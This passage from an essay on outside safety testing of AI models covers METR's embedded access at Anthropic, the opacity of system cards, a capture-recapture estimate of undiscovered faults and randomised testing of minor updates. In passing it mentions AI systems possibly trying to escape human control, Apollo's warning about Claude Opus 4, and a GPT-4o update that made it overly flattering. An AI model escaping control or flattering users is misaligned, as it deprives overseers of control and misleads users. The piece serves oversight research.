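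The terms have also improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis, whereas it had a veto under the arrangement for the review published five days later. It can still redact confidential information, as it did heavily in November.

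Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors check a company's claims against an agreed standard, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies don't make precise claims about this risk either, so auditors would have little to verify even on better terms. Cotra thinks the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on private judgments, and wants companies to publish more of the evidence. Embedded assessors get better evidence partly by agreeing to keep much of it secret, so embedding can't replace publication.

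Assessors already working inside the company wouldn't need to wait for a testing window. They could examine early checkpoints for months and know what had changed. But the proposal doesn't let them stop a launch. They would take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, they would also be able to go to a government if everyone else had failed to act.

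### Why the record is hard to read

Developers choose most of what the public learns about these tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that readers usually can't tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Anthropic wrote that outside findings contributed to its decision to launch Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A company could truthfully write that whether the findings almost stopped the launch or were reassuring results it read shortly beforehand.

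A company may leave out a fault because it is embarrassing, but it may also leave out a success, so the bias can go either way. If a tester finds a flaw in a filter and an engineer fixes it the next day, neither may think it worth mentioning in the system card. Testing that works well and early could therefore leave less of a public record than testing that fails.

Even a complete count of faults wouldn't be enough without knowing how many the company had already found. In an invented example, a company's own team finds 40 faults in a model and an outside team, working separately, finds 20. If 10 of the outsiders' faults are also on the company's list, the company had caught about half of what there was to find, so the model has about 80 faults in total:

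total faults ≈ (40 × 20) / 10 = 80

Together the teams have found 50, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. But if only 2 of the outsiders' faults are on the company's list, the estimated total rises to 400, and about 342 remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to catch the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

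In both versions of the example, the company could write in its system card that outside testers found 20 faults and that it fixed them all. To judge whether to worry, readers would need to know how many of those faults the company had also found itself, and system cards don't usually include that number. A company could produce it with little effort by recording the faults it already knows about before it opens the outsiders' report. That record would also show which findings were new, which is the hardest thing to establish about Apollo's warning on Claude Opus 4.

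Nobody can observe how the same launch would have gone without outside testing. Comparing different launches doesn't solve this, because developers tend to arrange the most testing for their most dangerous models. Those models may have more faults after release than models that nobody outside tested, which would make the testing look useless or even harmful. Developers may also work harder beforehand when they expect outsiders to look, as Anthropic did when it gathered transcripts for METR.

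A developer could get better evidence on whether outside testing helps by experimenting with its minor updates. If it released a dozen in a year, it could pick six at random for outside testing, then compare how many serious faults users reported in the two groups within a month of release. The sample would be small, and it would be reckless to skip outside testing for a model that might help someone make a weapon. But the experiment would suit updates like the one that made GPT-4o overly flattering.
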